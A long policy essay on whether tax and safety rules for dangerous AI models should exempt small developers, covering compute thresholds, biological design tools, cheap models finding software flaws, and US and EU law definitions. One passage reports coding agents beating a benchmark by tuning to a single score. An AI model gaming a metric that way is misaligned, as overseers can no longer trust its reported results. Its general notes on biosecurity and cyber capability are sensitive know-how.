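# Exempting or covering small developers of dangerous AI models

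## What a small-developer exemption is

A small-developer exemption is a rule that frees AI developers below a set size from a tax or a safety duty. A small developer can be a university lab, a non-profit, a startup or one person at home. Size can mean revenue, headcount, spending, or the amount of computing used to train a model. Tax lawyers call the general form a de minimis exemption: the state exempts the smallest payers because collecting from them, or making them comply, would cost more than it is worth. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, the legal economist Kaplow (2019) ranks such exemptions among the most common features of regulation. They are awkward in AI because some models that could help a person cause mass harm are cheap to train and come from small developers.

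A university group of ten might train a protein design model for a few thousand dollars and release it free with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, run it and modify it. The model is a biological design tool, which learns from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. The price is realistic. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, cost about $10,000 to train over four weeks on eight graphics chips. *HD-Prot* (2025) estimates a cost of 2,960 yuan (around $400) for building one protein model on top of an existing one, and 31,584 yuan (around $4,500) for a close rival.

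Suppose legislators pass a levy on dangerous AI models, designed for companies that take in billions of dollars a year. It requires an annual return, an outside assessment of each model's hazards, and a payment. A small group that earns nothing from its model and employs nobody to handle compliance may well stop publishing if the levy applies to it, even if its model is harmless. But if legislators exempt every developer of that size, they also exempt a lab whose equally cheap model could help someone design a more transmissible virus.

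### The logic of a corrective levy

A corrective levy is a tax meant to make a developer pay for the expected harm its model imposes on others. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. Expected harm is the probability of the damage multiplied by its size. If releasing a model adds one chance in a million of an outbreak that would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $10,000, which can be more than the model cost to train.

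Suppose a developer does an amount x of some risky activity, gains B(x) from it after paying its own costs, and imposes expected harm H(x) on everyone else. Without intervention, it continues until one more unit adds nothing to B. Society as a whole would be better off if it stopped earlier, when the last unit adds as much to H as to B. A levy per unit equal to the harm from that last unit gives the developer a reason to stop there. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, therefore repeat the usual advice for AI, which is to set the rate close to the marginal external cost. The rate need not be constant, since the state can use a nonlinear tax schedule where harm is nonlinear, as Kaplow and Shavell point out in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*.

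This calculation does not depend on the developer's size. An ideal levy would charge a harmless lab nothing and a dangerous lab a great deal, so it would need no exemption for small developers. The case for exempting anyone rests on the cost of working out who owes what, which the ideal ignores.

That drawback is serious here. Shavell (2010) observes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that a tax gives the wrong incentives when it cannot reflect everything that significantly affects expected harm, and he regards this as the typical situation. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risk from AI inherently speculative. A real levy therefore has to be based on something countable, such as electricity, profits or, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests, the number of operations each company's computers perform. Each of these reflects a developer's size much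 better than the danger of a protein model.

A corrective tax also has less effect on a lab that releases its model for free. Faivre and Cen list three responses to such a tax: do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise prices so that customers use less. A lab that gives its model away has no price to raise, and once the weights are public it can't control how much anyone uses them. Its only real decision comes before release, so a levy due with the next year's tax return helps only if the lab expected it when making that decision.

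### Compliance costs and four kinds of relief

Compliance cost is what a developer spends to obey a rule, excluding taxes. Some of it is fixed, such as the cost of reading the law, hiring an adviser, and setting up records. The rest grows with activity, such as the cost of testing each additional model. *Does Size Matter?*, Bradford's economic study of small-business exemptions, reports that many empirical studies find economies of scale in the fixed costs and in some of the variable costs.

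Suppose a rule costs every developer $50,000 a year plus 0.1% of its budget. A lab with a budget of $500,000 spends $50,500 on compliance, or about 10% of its budget. A company with a budget of $5 billion spends $5.05 million, or about 0.1%. This disproportion is the usual reason for exempting small developers, and it concerns the burden of compliance rather than what their models can do. It would apply equally to a lab that models enzymes for washing powder and to one that models how viruses evade vaccines.

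Faivre and Cen think a tax is easier on small firms than other AI rules, because every firm already files tax returns and can hire an accountant. That is plausible for a levy on electricity or profits, where the figures are already in the accounts, but much less plausible for a levy on expected harm. An accountant cannot judge whether a protein model is dangerous, so the lab would have to pay a specialist.

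A law can spare small developers in at least four ways, which people often confuse. Suppose a levy takes 10% of what a developer spends on computing for training, and the law treats any developer that spends under $1 million as small.

- Full exemption: a startup that spends $400,000 pays nothing and files nothing, where the ordinary bill would be $40,000.
- Reduced rate: the same startup pays 5%, or $20,000, and files a return like everyone else.
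- Taper, a relief that shrinks gradually as size grows: the discount is 100% at $1 million and falls steadily to zero at $2 million, so a developer that spends $1.5 million gets half off its $150,000 bill and pays $75,000.
- Exemption from filing only: the startup still bears the full $40,000, but its cloud provider adds the sum to the invoice and sends it to the government, and the startup fills in no form.

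The fourth device addresses fixed costs directly while still taxing the harm. It depends on separating the taxpayer, who owes the money, from the remitter, who hands it over. The Tax Foundation, a US tax research group, similarly distinguishes tax relief for small firms from lighter compliance requirements, and based on its reading of recent research, it argues that legislators should put lighter compliance first. Under full exemption, unlike the other three devices, the authorities may never learn that the developer exists. This hardly matters for an ordinary tax, but for a rule about dangerous models it could matter more than the lost revenue. Some proposals therefore impose a light duty, such as registering or answering a short questionnaire, even on exempt developers.

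### Notches and kinks

The effect of growing past the exemption threshold depends on how a developer's obligations increase with its size. *Bunching* (2016), a review of research on how people respond to thresholds, distinguishes notches from kinks. At a notch, often called a cliff, the total burden jumps, so a developer that grows slightly can end up worse off. A kink involves no jump, but the burden rises faster with further growth.

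The tax scholar Shaviro (2010) illustrates the difference with a 10% income tax that starts at $100,000. The table adds a third income to his example.

| Shape | Rule | Tax on $99,999.99 | Tax on $100,000 | Tax on $110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notch | 10% of all income once it reaches $100,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Kink | 10% of income above $100,000 only | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Under the notch, a person who earns $110,000 keeps $99,000, less than someone who earns a cent below the line. They would have to earn more than about $111,000 to keep more than that person. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes a property tax in Jerusalem that charged a higher rate on the whole flat once it exceeded 120 square metres, which raised the tax by 1,682 shekels a year. According to local anecdote, some residents bought two smaller adjoining flats and knocked down the wall between them. Economists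 call the excess of people or firms just below such a line "bunching", whether they stayed small or only reported that they did.

A taper removes the jump but increases the charge on each additional dollar of spending. In the example above, that charge rises from 10 cents at $1 million to nearly 30 cents just short of $2 million, because each extra dollar both adds to the developer's bill and shrinks its discount. US legislators accepted this kind of trade-off in 2010, when they replaced the sharp income limit on an $8,000 credit for first-time home buyers with a gradual phase-out.

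Notches work especially badly in taxes meant to correct a harm, because the harm seldom jumps at the legal threshold. Slemrod reports a calculation he made with James Sallee about taxes and subsidies that changed in steps with a car's fuel economy. Near a step, carmakers gained an average of $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, while the social benefit was about $800. The changes carmakers made in response cost more than they were worth, and the net loss was five times as large as the gain from a smooth incentive. Safety duties are harder to vary gradually than taxes because a developer either commissions a hazard assessment or does not, so a size threshold in a safety rule will usually be a notch.

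### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Some thresholds measure the model instead of the developer. The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

Supporters of training compute as the measure made their case for general-purpose models such as chatbots. They argued that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws, and that lower error tends to bring more capability. A more capable model can do more for someone who misuses it, and more people come to rely on it. The measure is also practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model,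 and nobody can easily reduce it without getting a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler list another merit of compute thresholds, which is that compute tracks cost. They estimate that, at 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A threshold at that level covers well-funded companies but not startups and academics, so it works as a small-developer exemption even where the law never mentions small developers.

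None of the three links is strong, and they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, good enough as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They were unsure whether it would work even for that purpose with biological tools. Research on scaling laws for these tools was thin, and the quality of the data mattered much more. The tools also needed roughly 100 times less compute, so any threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many developers. RoseTTAFold used at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about what two of those A100 chips could perform in a week.

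Other work from the period also shows that size and ability can be only loosely related in this field. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained a protein model with 35 million parameters and got prediction scores comparable to those of models with 15 billion and 100 billion. This result concerns predicting protein sequences and does not show that small models are as dangerous as large ones.

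The cost of entry has since fallen a long way. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from a description, given the training data and 12 hours on a single graphics chip. One target was ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape. Attempts cost $19.22 on average. The best agent, working from the full paper, averaged 109.5% of the original's score on its main measure, and matched the original even with only the abstract. The paper attributes scores above 100% to agents tuning for that one number. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, and the two tools that agents rebuilt are far from the most compute-intensive in the field. Still, when an attempt costs about $19, no plausible threshold in dollars or operations would separate a research institute from a hobbyist.

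Compute thresholds can be ambiguous for narrow cyber models, which developers build or adapt mainly to find or exploit software flaws. A startup can make one by fine-tuning a large general model that someone else trained. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original compute. The startup's own computing is therefore tiny, but the total may exceed the threshold if the original training is included. A drafter who uses compute has to say whether to include it.

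### The two errors

An exemption can be so narrow that it burdens many harmless developers, or so broad that it excuses the few dangerous ones. Faivre and Cen describe the same two errors in taxes generally, as overtaxing useful activity and undertaxing harmful activity.

Halstead writes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that most of these tools present limited risks, while some could pose major ones by making deadlier attacks possible. Suppose there are 1,000 small developers, five of them with dangerous models, and a rule that costs each developer $50,000. Covering everyone would cost $50 million, of which $49.75 million would fall on the 995 developers without dangerous models. Exempting everyone would save the full $50 million but leave the five dangerous developers uncovered. Kaplow adds that the harm from exempting dangerous developers can grow, because an exemption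 draws harmful activity towards exempt firms.

Moving the size threshold usually reduces one error, exempting dangerous models or covering harmless ones, by increasing the other. It can reduce both only if a developer's size predicts how dangerous its models are, and for narrow models size is a poor predictor. To do better, a drafter needs a second test based on the model itself. One such test is a hazard override, which withdraws the exemption from any model judged dangerous enough, whatever the size of its developer.

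Much of the confusion comes from treating "small developer", "small model" and "low risk" as one property. AlphaFold 2, a narrow protein-structure model, came from Google DeepMind, part of one of the largest companies in the world. A three-person startup that fine-tunes a large open-weights model is a small developer with a large model. The university group of ten is a small developer with a small model, but neither fact determines whether its protein model is safe to publish. Revenue and headcount measure the developer's size, while operations and parameters measure the model's size. The danger depends on what the model can do and who can get access to it.

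## Finding out which small developers build dangerous models

To judge an exemption, a drafter needs to know how many small developers release models that anyone can obtain and that could do serious harm, but nobody has that number. In biology, one team has counted published models and another has scored a few dozen tools for danger, which together give a rough answer. There is less evidence on cyber models, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products.

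### Who makes biological models

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since about September 2024. The research institute, which tracks AI progress, searched three collections of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidates. It used language models to discard papers that did not describe the training of a relevant model, and to record each remaining model's size, training data, safeguards and availability. Researchers checked by hand the 72 models they considered notable and every entry that reported a safeguard. The accuracy of the other entries depends on how well the language models read the papers.

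Universities produced the vast majority of the models, ahead of research institutes and companies. The exact share is uncertain because the team could link only about 72% of the models to an organisation. The method also favours universities, because academics publish papers while a drug company that builds a model for its own chemists may publish nothing. This bias matters less when deciding on an exemption, because outsiders can't easily misuse a model that never leaves a company's servers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) likewise says that many tools and datasets from drug and biotech companies are proprietary, so access is already restricted, and that the open ones, including those from academia, are more worrying.

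Companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models, which casts some doubt on the idea that the danger comes from small labs. A model counted as notable if, for example, its paper had over 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, or if a well-known group built it. Companies are prominent partly because they build the database's frontier large language models (the most advanced general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6). Epoch AI's percentages imply that there are about 22 of these, nearly a third of the notable list. Notability also measures attention, and an obscure model can be dangerous. The pattern still matters to a drafter, because if the models people actually use come mostly from companies, exempting academics would reduce coverage less than the headline count suggests.

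Only 3.2% of all the models have any documented safeguard, such as filtering outputs, restricting who may use the model, or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. The figure is 95% for frontier language models and 1.4% for everything else (about 17 of more than 1,170 models). A model of washing-powder enzymes, for example, needs no safeguard, so the low figure doesn't prove that developers are reckless.

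Having a safeguard doesn't prove much either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how the non-profit Arc Institute excluded viruses known to infect humans from the training data for Evo 2, its large genomic model. The startup EvolutionaryScale did something similar for the open version of its protein model ESM3. But anyone can download both models' weights, and Epoch AI points out that further training on the missing kind of data can restore what the developer left out.

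Risk assessments before release are just as rare. About 2.5% of the models have one on record, and frontier language models account for 60% of those, which leaves roughly a dozen biological models whose developers documented the risks. A regulator could not use existing paperwork to identify which small developers build dangerous models.

Most developers share at least part of their work. About 58% of the models come with public code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through an interface the developer controls. Outsiders could get more than 23% of the models working, because someone with the data and the training code can retrain a model from scratch if it is cheap to train.

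About one model in five (253 of the 1,196) is a fine-tuned version of an existing one. The most common base is ESM-2, Meta's family of protein models, with 58 models built on it. Many small developers therefore publish models that a very large company mostly paid to develop.

Epoch AI has estimates of training compute for only a small subset of specialised biological models, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. One A100 chip at full speed could complete the smallest run in about five minutes. The database's compilers estimate that the largest cost in the high millions of dollars, although at Heim and Koessler's prices it would cost less than $1 million. A threshold of 10^25 operations would exempt every specialised biological model that has a compute estimate. The compilers deliberately give compute little emphasis because data seems to limit biological models more, and they suspect that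 compute matters even less for misuse.

### Which biological tools look dangerous

The scoring comes from the Global Risk Index, a 2025 project of the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the project team divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogen properties, and found 1,131 tools. They shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. They then gave each of the 57 a single score, based on their assessment of what it could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was.

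RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that someone should follow up case by case. Another 29 called for no immediate action. Several of the Red tools do things like predicting how a pandemic pathogen might escape immunity, which helps vaccine designers and could also help an attacker. RAND is now building a continuously updated version, with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools.

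The team picked the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities, so 13 out of 57 is not the share of dangerous tools in the whole field. If none of the tools they left out would have scored Red, the share is 13 in 1,131, or just over 1%. That is the lowest possible share on this scoring, and it is about double the five in a thousand in the last section's invented example.

Anyone can get most of the Red tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the fully open-source share at 61.5%, which works out at eight of the 13. But this figure is partly circular, because availability counts towards a tool's score. Of two equally capable tools, the open one is more likely to be rated Red.

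*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the 57 tools in the same index showed no correlation between capability for misuse and accessibility. This suggests that developers don't generally restrict access to their riskier tools, though a sample of 57 could have missed a weak tendency to do so. Some developers do restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, limits AlphaProteo, its protein design model, to selected researchers. But this requires staff to vet applicants, which a university group of ten does not have.

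It isn't clear how many of the 13 came from small labs, because Zakaria breaks the tools down by category and country but not by developer. Universities build most published models and most Red tools are fully open, so several of the 13 probably came from universities. This is an inference from two separate datasets, so a drafter should check the actual list of developers before relying on it.

University labs are also hard to classify by size. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the release of RFdiffusion3 by the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. The tool does work that used to need several specialised models, runs about ten times faster than its predecessor, and is open source. The university takes in billions of dollars a year, so the developer is large if a law measures the whole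 university's revenue but tiny if it measures only the research group's income from the tool.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

A high score for misuse potential is an expert judgement, and some experts think the tools can do much less than people fear. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies, found that no available AI tool could design a new working virus from scratch. It also describes biological models as limited in predicting how a pathogen causes disease. The obstacle was a lack of data connecting a virus's genetic sequence to how it replicates, spreads and harms its host, which more computing would not have fixed.

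Part of that finding is now out of date. Zakaria cites researchers who used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made the viruses in the laboratory and showed that some could kill *E. coli*. These viruses are far simpler than the ones that cause pandemics and do not infect people. The wider limitation seems to have lasted longer. NTI reports that, as of spring 2026, new evaluations still found that large biological models generalise poorly beyond their training data, and experts described the period as one of refinement without fundamental change.

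Other sceptics object to the evidence more than to the tools. They argue that anyone claiming a model raises biological risk needs a sound account of how an attacker would use it and a robust way to test that account. They find the existing studies early-stage, often speculative, and weak in method or transparency, and conclude that current language models and biological tools pose no immediate risk.

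The criticism of the studies is fair, but I think the conclusion goes too far, since missing tests are not evidence of safety.

Those tests are scarce because few people have the skills to run them, and most of those people are still training at universities or earning large salaries in industry. A catalogue can record a model's size, its safeguards and whether its weights are public, but not necessarily what the model can do, as *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out. Until more models are tested, the 13 Red tools are better treated as candidates for a closer look than as proven dangers.

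### Small models and the Mythos flaw

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, restricted access to it, and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take complete control of certain machines. Within two days AISLE, a startup that sells AI systems for finding and fixing flaws, published a test of whether cheaper models could also find that flaw.

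Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE isolated the function containing the flaw, told each model how the function fitted into the wider system and which input came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

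Models that called all code dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this, AISLE gave six of the models the repaired function, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Results on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, were also uneven. One model worked out the whole problem, while another called the code robust.

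The eight models were also not all small, since DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. None came from a small developer. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made some of them, and other well-funded AI companies made the rest.

Semgrep, another security company, thought AISLE had made the task too easy. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models eight attempts at each of the two flaws, with a plain instruction to find the vulnerability. Three were flagship models from large companies, and two came from the open-model makers DeepSeek and Alibaba. None gave a fully correct answer on either flaw when they had to search the whole source file, but they did much better when shown only the relevant function. On the FreeBSD flaw, all three flagship models then identified the nature of the bug, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus matched the best two in six of its eight attempts. Semgrep did not test AISLE's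 smallest models, so its results don't contradict AISLE's, but they do show that much of the difficulty is in finding the relevant code.

AISLE then ran a harder test, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner asks a cheap model about every file in turn, then has it review its own findings. Given the whole 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, the smallest open model found the flaw in two of three runs, and it did not flag the repaired file in any of three. AISLE next ran the scanner over the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's smallest model and giving it no hint of where to look. The scanner reported hundreds of suspected flaws, and reviewers who checked the top 30 to 40 found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All of this work cost under $100 in model fees.

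This is much better evidence that cheap models can find real flaws, but AISLE tuned the prompts for one family of flaws, and people and stronger coding assistants did the final sorting. Fort also expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex bugs that AISLE has found by other means. Both companies reached conclusions that suit what they sell. AISLE argues that the value lies in the system around the model, and Semgrep argues that models do best when conventional software first picks out the suspicious code.

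An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and exploiting it to making the lockpick. The two skills seem to depend on model size to different degrees. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded rose sharply after the model's release, but so did spending on the search for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw.

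So small models could already do much of the searching by mid-2026, though the largest models were still clearly better at building attacks. That is mildly reassuring for anyone drafting an exemption, because the leading companies are far too big to qualify. But their seven-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

### Who counts as the developer of a cyber tool

AISLE's scanner is a single file of about 1,700 lines of code that sends questions to other companies' models. AISLE trained no model to build it, so the company would owe nothing under a levy on training compute, and a safety rule for model developers would not apply to it even if it had a billion dollars in revenue. An exemption for small developers therefore makes no difference to a business like this. To cover it, a drafter would have to regulate systems built on models, or rely on the model's original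 developer to control what customers do, which fails when the model has open weights.

Some startups and universities train narrow cyber models, usually by fine-tuning general ones. Researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague made Hackphyr, a 7-billion-parameter model for attacking simulated networks that runs on a single graphics chip. WhiteRabbitNeo, a family of open-weights models for both attack and defence, is associated with the startup Kindo. Both appeared well over a year before Mythos Preview, so they are evidence that small developers make such models, but not that these models are now dangerous.

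Specialised training can help a small model. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* describes a 20-billion-parameter cyber model that ranked first at matching bug reports to the right type of weakness, with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same maker in second place. However, this is a sorting task for defenders, so doing well at it is little evidence that a model can break into systems.

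AlphaFold 2 is one of several narrow models from large companies. OpenAI has GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for biology, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

### How fast capable models are shrinking

The lead of the largest models matters less if small ones catch up quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models on six general tests. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model scored only 52%, so the trend describes models well behind the frontier, and Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Even if such tuning explains much of the trend, a size limit that separates weak models from strong ones today would soon stop doing so.

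Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, also estimated how much computing a criminal would need to run disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Each campaign was based on a real case. Puri broke each one into pieces of text, image and audio, and measured how much computing each piece took on an older data-centre chip. Ten such chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing than the highest estimate for any of the campaigns.

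A compute threshold low enough to catch these developers would catch academics first. Puri measured the computing needed for some ordinary work: protein structure prediction, object recognition for self-driving cars, transcription of customer calls, spam detection and the training of a recommendation system. Each needed more than any of the campaigns did. The computing used for a single biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A small-developer exemption based on compute would therefore favour people who misuse AI over academics.

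This result has two limits. Puri mostly measured the computing needed to *use* a model, whereas most AI thresholds concern the computing needed to train one. The campaigns are also fraud and propaganda, not engineered pathogens or attacks on software. They can do a lot of damage, but the people who run them usually download a model someone else made, so an exemption for developers would have little effect on them. The overlap in computing needs still applies to biology, since a protein model for medicine and one for harm can need the same amount of computing.

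### Whether the danger is moving to large general models

If general models replaced specialised ones, exempting small developers would matter much less, because the dangerous models would all come from companies that nobody proposes to exempt. There are some signs that this is happening in biology.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations in June 2026. OpenAI's biological risk filters were switched off for the tests. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein design workflows. This fits the experiment in the last section, in which coding agents rebuilt a protein design tool for about $19.

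But the general models have not replaced the specialised ones, which protein design workflows still use, for example, to predict which candidate designs will bind to their target. Designing a protein also falls far short of building a pathogen, so a model's success at it is only indirect evidence of danger.

General models may make small labs' tools more dangerous. Many of these tools are awkward to install and run, which has probably kept some people from misusing them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. Agents might also help people approximate tools that developers have restricted, or restore abilities that developers filtered out.

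A protein model that was fairly safe when a university released it in 2024 could therefore become more dangerous in 2027 because someone else released a better agent. This makes assessments at release less reliable. It also means large developers share responsibility, since they can control what their agents do with other people's tools. There is still a case for examining the small lab, because an attacker could use an open-weights agent that nobody controls.

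### Who is small, who is dangerous, and how sure the evidence is

The table puts these groups side by side. "Dangerous" here means able to make a serious contribution to mass harm.

| Developer | Small? | Dangerous? | How sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University and institute labs that publish biological models | Usually, if the law measures the lab and not the whole university | Mostly not, with some exceptions | Fairly sure that they build most published models, much less sure which ones are dangerous |
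| Developers of the 13 Red tools | Unknown, probably a mixture | High concern on expert scoring | Moderately sure about the tools, unsure about the developers' size |
| Non-profits and startups with large biological models, such as Evo 2 and ESM3 | Depends on the measure, since training is expensive but revenue may be low | Possibly, because others can undo the filtering of training data | Unsure, as there are few direct tests |
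| Drug companies with in-house models | Often not | Less exposed, because access is restricted | Unsure, because they publish little |
| Startups and universities that fine-tune cyber models | Usually | Not shown | Very unsure |
| Startups that build cyber systems on other companies' models | Often, but they may train nothing | Able to find real flaws cheaply; ability to build attacks not shown | Moderately sure, though the main tests come from companies with products to sell |
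| Companies with the largest general models | No | Yes for cyberattacks, increasingly plausible for biology | Fairly sure for cyber, less sure for biology |

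## Reading what current AI laws and tax proposals exempt

AI laws usually exempt small developers through the definitions of which models and companies they cover, rather than in a separate clause. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". To find out who is exempt from those duties, a reader has to trace that term through the definitions of frontier developer, frontier model and foundation model, because a developer has to meet all of them to be covered.

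Five questions bring out the hidden exemption in most laws:

- Does the law measure the model's training compute, the developer's revenue, or both?
- Where is the line, and whose revenue or compute counts towards it?
- What kinds of model does the law cover? A definition can leave out narrow models of every size.
- Which institutions are exempt by name?
- Can an official bring in a model below the line because it is dangerous?

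### California and New York

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are entities under the same control, so a ten-person subsidiary of Google that trained a frontier model would be large.

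Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and summarise their risk assessments.

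Falling below the revenue threshold therefore only reduces a developer's duties. The full exemption comes from the compute threshold, which is about a hundred times the estimated compute used for the largest specialised biological model in Epoch AI's database. Even a protein model above that threshold would probably be exempt, because it learns from one kind of data and produces one kind of output.

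No official can extend SB 53 to a smaller model on the grounds that it is dangerous. In their findings, the legislators supported sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that those companies' foundation models may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The second finding does not cover narrow models. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the review is meant to keep them focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, so it is unlikely to bring in a university lab.

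New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definitions as California's law. Legislators replaced its original text in early 2026, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and test for a foundation model. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

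The rewrite of the RAISE Act removed a provision aimed at smaller models. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the version signed in December 2025, which also covered models made by knowledge distillation. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The new definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation.

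Only New York explicitly exempts universities. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two states by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the exemption covers accredited colleges and universities that are engaged in academic research. The Act also exempts the Empire AI Consortium and Institute by name. The National Law Review, writing before the amendment passed, adds another condition, that the university must not later transfer the intellectual property rights to a commercial entity. Morrison Foerster lists no such condition for the amended Act. A university that plans to sell a model or move it into a startup should first have a lawyer check the exceptions in section 1426.

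State universities may not need the exemption. The Act applies to a "person", and its definition lists various kinds of business and then "any other nongovernmental organization". A state university could argue that the Act doesn't cover it because it is a government body, an argument not open to a private university.

The exemption makes no practical difference to protein labs, because a lab would need it only if it trained a general model costing tens of millions of dollars. Deleting the exemption would not bring any known protein model under the Act.

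### The EU AI Act and the case of ESM3

The EU sets a much lower compute threshold and no minimum revenue, but it mostly exempts biological models because of the kind of output they produce. The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models (Hopkins 2025, *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*). Developers of ordinary models must keep documentation and share information with regulators, while developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce the dangers. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and regulators can also designate individual models below that threshold. But only general-purpose models can legally count as having systemic risk.

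Paragraph 17 of the EU AI Office's guidelines describes a general-purpose model as one that was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A training run of that size costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Under paragraph 20, a model outside this description can still qualify in exceptional cases, if it shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

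ESM3-large, the biggest version of EvolutionaryScale's protein model, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is ten times the threshold in paragraph 17, so it meets the compute test. However, it generates protein sequences, which are not language in the ordinary sense. Unless regulators read "language" broadly or apply paragraph 20, ESM3-large is not a general-purpose model, and its developer has none of these duties. If it did qualify, its developer would have only the documentation duties unless regulators designated the model individually, because its training compute is a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

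Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, proposes two ways to close the gap. One is that the AI Office could state that protein and DNA sequences count as language, since the guidelines never restrict the word to human language. This would be quick, but it would be a strained interpretation, because the paragraph that uses the word describes language as text or audio.

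The other route is to treat ESM3-large as general under paragraph 20, because it handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins. This is more convincing, although the word "exceptionally" suggests that regulators meant to use the paragraph rarely. Hopkins also argues that narrow biological models should qualify when their output can feed into other models, as when one model designs a viral genome and another predicts how virulent it is. That test seems too broad, because almost any useful scientific program produces output that another program can use.

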